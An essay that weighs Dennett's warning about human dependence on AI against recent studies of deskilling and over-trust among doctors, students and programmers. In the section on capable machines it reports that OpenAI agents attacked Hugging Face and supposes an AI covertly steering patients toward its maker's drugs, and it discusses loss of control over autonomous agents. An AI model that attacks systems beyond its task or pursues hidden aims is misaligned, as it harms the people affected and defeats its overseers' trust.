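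The argument is a chain of plausible mechanisms, and nobody has measured how strong most of them are. Citizens could keep their power in other ways, by owning shares in the machines or by using AI to watch their governments more closely. People who lose their jobs also keep their right to vote. Still, the argument undermines Dennett's contrast between dependence on machines as the real danger and superintelligence as a distraction. If dependence makes a later loss of control more likely, people who fear superintelligence have a reason to work on Dennett's problem, and he had less reason to tell them they were wasting their time.

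### Machines that are no longer clueless

In 2015 Dennett feared machines that were "basically clueless in almost all regards". This was a fair description of Watson, but it fits the systems of 2026 badly. They write, test and repair software, and one produced hundreds of papers on open mathematical problems.

Dennett's argument doesn't depend on whether these systems comprehend anything, although he could have replied, perhaps correctly, that they are still competent without comprehension. If a diagnosis is right, the patient doesn't care whether the machine understood it. The argument requires that people give machines more authority than the machines can reliably handle. This can remain true as machines improve, if people keep giving them harder jobs.

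Improvement can even make machines harder to supervise. A doctor who checks 50 of a machine's reports a day will find about five mistakes a day if one report in ten is wrong. If only one in a thousand is wrong, the doctor will find a mistake about once every 20 working days, and may have stopped reading carefully by then. Improvement also strengthens Dennett's point about sensible choices, because it would be foolish not to give more capable machines more jobs, and people could then lose more skills. But it weakens his claim that people over-credit machines, since a more capable machine deserves more credit.

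Dennett didn't account for a machine that understands its task well enough but does something else. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July understood their task well enough. A doctor who had kept up their skills and had no illusions about a machine's accuracy could still miss that it was steering patients, a few at a time, towards its maker's drugs. Dennett's two conditions for safe use therefore need a third, that the machine has the aims its users think it has.

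His own remarks in 2019 raise the same worry. He said engineers could build an agent with goals of its own in two ways. They could write the goals in from the top down, which he thought would be brittle and very difficult, or they could let systems learn and evolve, in which case, he said, "we will not be in control" of how much autonomy they have. This didn't frighten him, because he believed anything of the kind was orders of magnitude away. Companies have since built agents largely by training them, which is much closer to the second way, and these agents already act on their own for long stretches. They may still be far from superintelligence, but the distance that reassured Dennett has shrunk a great deal, and he relied on that distance when he ranked the dangers.

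The rest of his argument also applies inside the companies where an intelligence explosion would start. His two conditions would require researchers there to know which of a model's judgments to doubt, and to be able to continue the work without it. Anthropic's staff can presumably still do both while Claude, by the company's measure, leads 26% of the work. If Claude led 90%, keeping people in practice would mean paying them to repeat research it had already done. A company that did this would fall behind its competitors unless they had to follow the same rule.

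## Experiments on lost skill and misplaced trust

Dennett predicted that people who leave work to machines would lose the skill to do it themselves and trust the machines too much. He offered examples but no measurements. Researchers have since tested both predictions on doctors, students and programmers, in studies lasting from ten minutes to several years.

### Doctors who look for polyps

Most of the evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors who find adenomas more often prevent more cancers, so clinics track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

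*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI (145 of 648). Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the drop.

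A change in the patients might explain the drop. The study compared two periods, not randomly assigned groups, and Poland suspended its screening programme between them. The centres took more people from their waiting lists and did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but another result suggests that lost skill doesn't fully explain it. Even with AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before they had any AI. They also found as many advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as before.

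*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no lasting change in how often doctors in Norway detected polyps. Thirteen doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

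The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and about 17 months passed between their first and third phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden some loss. The doctors also estimated polyp size themselves, whereas a laboratory has to confirm an adenoma.

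Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. When the Polish doctors worked without AI, they were still using it on other days, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If that is right, the Polish doctors may have fallen into a habit of looking less carefully, which fades once doctors stop using AI. That would be less serious than the permanent loss of skill Dennett feared.

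A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found that detection without AI held steady, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. But doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years. A review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### People who are still learning

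The evidence of harm is stronger for people who haven't yet learned a skill, because researchers have tested them in randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a scientific journal in 2025) describes one at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some practised with an ordinary chatbot, some with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI.

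KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on the later test. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems, but did only about as well on the test as students without AI. Knowledge at Wharton reports that students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned.

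The experiment covered one school, one subject and a few hours of teaching. The researchers gave the tutor, but not the chatbot, both the solutions and instructions to offer hints, so some of the tutor's advantage may have come from making fewer mistakes. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* finds several recent, rigorous studies that favour AI tutoring systems, but warns that many claims about AI in education go beyond the evidence.

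Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested adults learning at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library, a collection of ready-made code, that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help or for the complete answer. On a quiz afterwards, without AI, this group scored 4.15 points out of 27 lower than the other half, about 15% of the marks (the paper gives 17%). They hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster either. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI programmers.

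Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how the programmers used the assistant. Four who had it write everything averaged 39%. Two who had it write code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% and were nearly as fast as those who delegated everything. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they remembered later.

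Both authors did the research at or with Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools, so the result runs against the company's commercial interest. They expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that complete whole tasks, because the user no longer has to think about what to ask. In an early trial of their experiment, about a quarter of the participants told not to use AI used it anyway.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger randomised experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions for about ten minutes, some with an AI assistant. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

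| Experiment | Solved after losing AI (%) | Solved by people who never had it (%) | Skipped after losing AI (%) | Skipped by people who never had it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first test | 57 | 74 | 20 | 11 |
| Fractions, second test | 71 | 77 | 10 | 7 |
| Reading | 76 | 89 | 8 | 1 |

The first result is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but the AI could solve those problems for people who couldn't. They therefore dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6.

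Adults who can add fractions don't forget how in ten minutes, so these experiments probably measure effort more than skill. Skipping more problems could account for up to half of the gap in each experiment. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and someone who has just lost an easy method may not bother with a hard one. In the second experiment, people who had asked the AI mainly for answers later solved 65% of the problems without it, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints and 77% for those who never had AI. As with the programmers, people chose how to use the AI.

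Two other studies fit this pattern. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people used AI more when it cost them less, and that those who asked for its help did worse once it was taken away. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-assisted practice were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of elite competitions. The study is observational, so weaker learners may have turned to AI because they were already struggling. But competitions that forbid AI may also reward people who use it to learn. If so, they would give schools and employers a fairly cheap way to protect skills.

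### Following wrong advice

Researchers can test whether people trust machines too much by giving them wrong advice from a machine and seeing how many follow it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who graded breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from about 82% to about 46%.

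Radiologists could still do better with the advice than without it, if it is right often enough. For example, if an inexperienced radiologist would be right 70% of the time alone, following the advice as these radiologists did would improve their results if the advice was right more than five times in six. An experiment with planted errors can measure how much harm a wrong suggestion does, but not how often wrong suggestions occur in a hospital.

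Office workers can make the same mistake. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found in 2023 that consultants completed 12.2% more tasks with AI, a figure that Shen and Tamkin cite. But on one task, chosen because it was beyond the AI's abilities, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. A newer model might well get that task right but fail on a different one, and its users would have to recognise that one too.

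People may also stop looking carefully before they receive any advice. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps, and another in which physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer when they expected AI to help. Both were early experiments that didn't track patient outcomes.

A 2025 survey of 319 knowledge workers by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues is weaker evidence, although it covers everyday work. People reported less mental effort when they used generative AI, and those with more confidence in it reported less critical thinking. But people are poor judges of their own thinking, and someone who uses AI mostly for easy jobs may report little effort because the jobs are easy. The survey didn't measure whether anyone's work got worse.

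People can also trust a machine too little. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have disliked the system and used it poorly. Some doctors found its sound signal disturbing and its false alarms tiring. The experiments support Dennett's claim that people make mistakes by following machines, but they don't show that people generally trust machines too much.

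### When losing a skill costs little

Losing a skill does little harm if the machine that replaced it is reliable and always available. Most adults can't work out a square root by hand, but this rarely harms them because calculators are cheap, almost never wrong and easy to replace. Practising a skill also takes time that people could spend on something else.

Liu and colleagues answer that fractions are a step towards algebra, so a child who leaves them to a machine may never be able to learn what comes next. This is a good reason to keep AI out of some lessons, but it doesn't apply to a doctor who learned the skill decades ago. For the doctor's patients, what matters is how much the machine helps when it works and how often it doesn't work.

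Suppose that a doctor's detection rate rises by G percentage points with the machine, compared with the doctor's original rate. When the machine is off, the rate falls L points below the original because the doctor is out of practice. Patients are then worse off on average if the machine is off in more than this share of examinations:

G / (G + L)

L was 6.0 points in the Polish study. G was 8.1 points, the gain with AI in a review of 20 randomised trials. With these values, patients would be worse off than before AI only if the machine were off in more than 8.1/14.1, or 57%, of examinations.

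However, Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in such trials may already have become worse at working without AI, which would make the machine look better than it is. If so, the 8.1 points should be added to the lower Polish rate of 22.4%. The doctor would then reach 30.5% with the machine, only 2.1 points above the original rate, and the break-even point would fall to 26%. The Polish doctors achieved 25.3% with AI, and at that rate patients would be worse off even if the machine never failed.

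A machine can also fail without anyone noticing. In the worst case, the doctor relies on it completely and finds nothing. The table shows how often each kind of failure has to happen before patients are worse off.

| Detection rate when the machine works | Machine off, doctor finds adenomas in 22.4% of examinations | Machine fails unnoticed, doctor finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 36.5% | 57% of examinations | 22% of examinations |
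| 30.5% | 26% of examinations | 7% of examinations |
| 25.3% | Worse off from the start | Worse off from the start |

In the first two rows, a machine that breaks down for a few days a year is well worth having. But in the second row, a hospital that installs the machine in only half its rooms harms its patients, because doctors who use it lose skills they need in the other rooms. Calculators rarely cause this problem because almost everyone has one all the time.

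The calculation counts all adenomas equally, though some matter more than others. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that AI's clearest benefit is finding very small polyps, and that nobody has shown this reduces deaths from cancer. AI also leads doctors to remove 39% more polyps of a kind that is usually harmless. If only advanced adenomas matter, the Polish doctors showed no measurable loss of skill.

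A clinic could keep its doctors in practice by switching the machine off in one examination in ten. If that were enough to preserve their skill, average detection would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, from 36.5% to 35.7%. Nobody has tested whether it is enough.

### From individuals to a civilisation

Dennett feared that a whole civilisation might become unable to take back control of its decisions. These studies measured individuals, most of them for less than a year. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and his colleagues describe, but ten minutes of work on fractions is weak evidence that a society could lose the ability to govern itself.

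*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Experiments can measure what people learn, but only in small groups. Records of AI use cover far more people but don't show what those people could do without AI. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

A society might recover even from a large average loss of skill if enough skilled people remained to take over essential work. If 10 of a hospital's 100 doctors stay in practice, they can treat the most urgent patients and retrain the others. If all 100 lose the skill, the hospital has to find teachers elsewhere. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that a new doctor needs several hundred colonoscopies to reach an adequate detection rate, which means months of work.

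This makes the results for learners more worrying than those for experienced doctors. A doctor who trained before AI may recover an old skill quickly, but one who never learned it would have to be taught, and once the older doctors retire, there may be nobody left to teach it. Researchers would have to follow trainees for ten or twenty years to see this happen, and generative AI has been in wide use for less than five.

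The break-even calculation is also a poor guide to Dennett's larger fear, because it averages failures over many patients and years. A machine that fails in one examination in a hundred does little harm if the failures are scattered. If every hospital uses the same system and a faulty update disables all of them for three or four days, the yearly failure rate is about the same, but no hospital can send its patients to another. And if people permanently lose control of something, the good years beforehand don't make up for the loss.

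Organisations could test their dependence more directly. A hospital could switch off its diagnostic software for a week, with extra staff ready to protect patients, and record which work slowed down, which mistakes increased and how long people took to recover. Repeating this every year would show whether the hospital was becoming less able to work without the software. An AI company could do the same with a research team. None of the researchers described here has tried this on a whole organisation.
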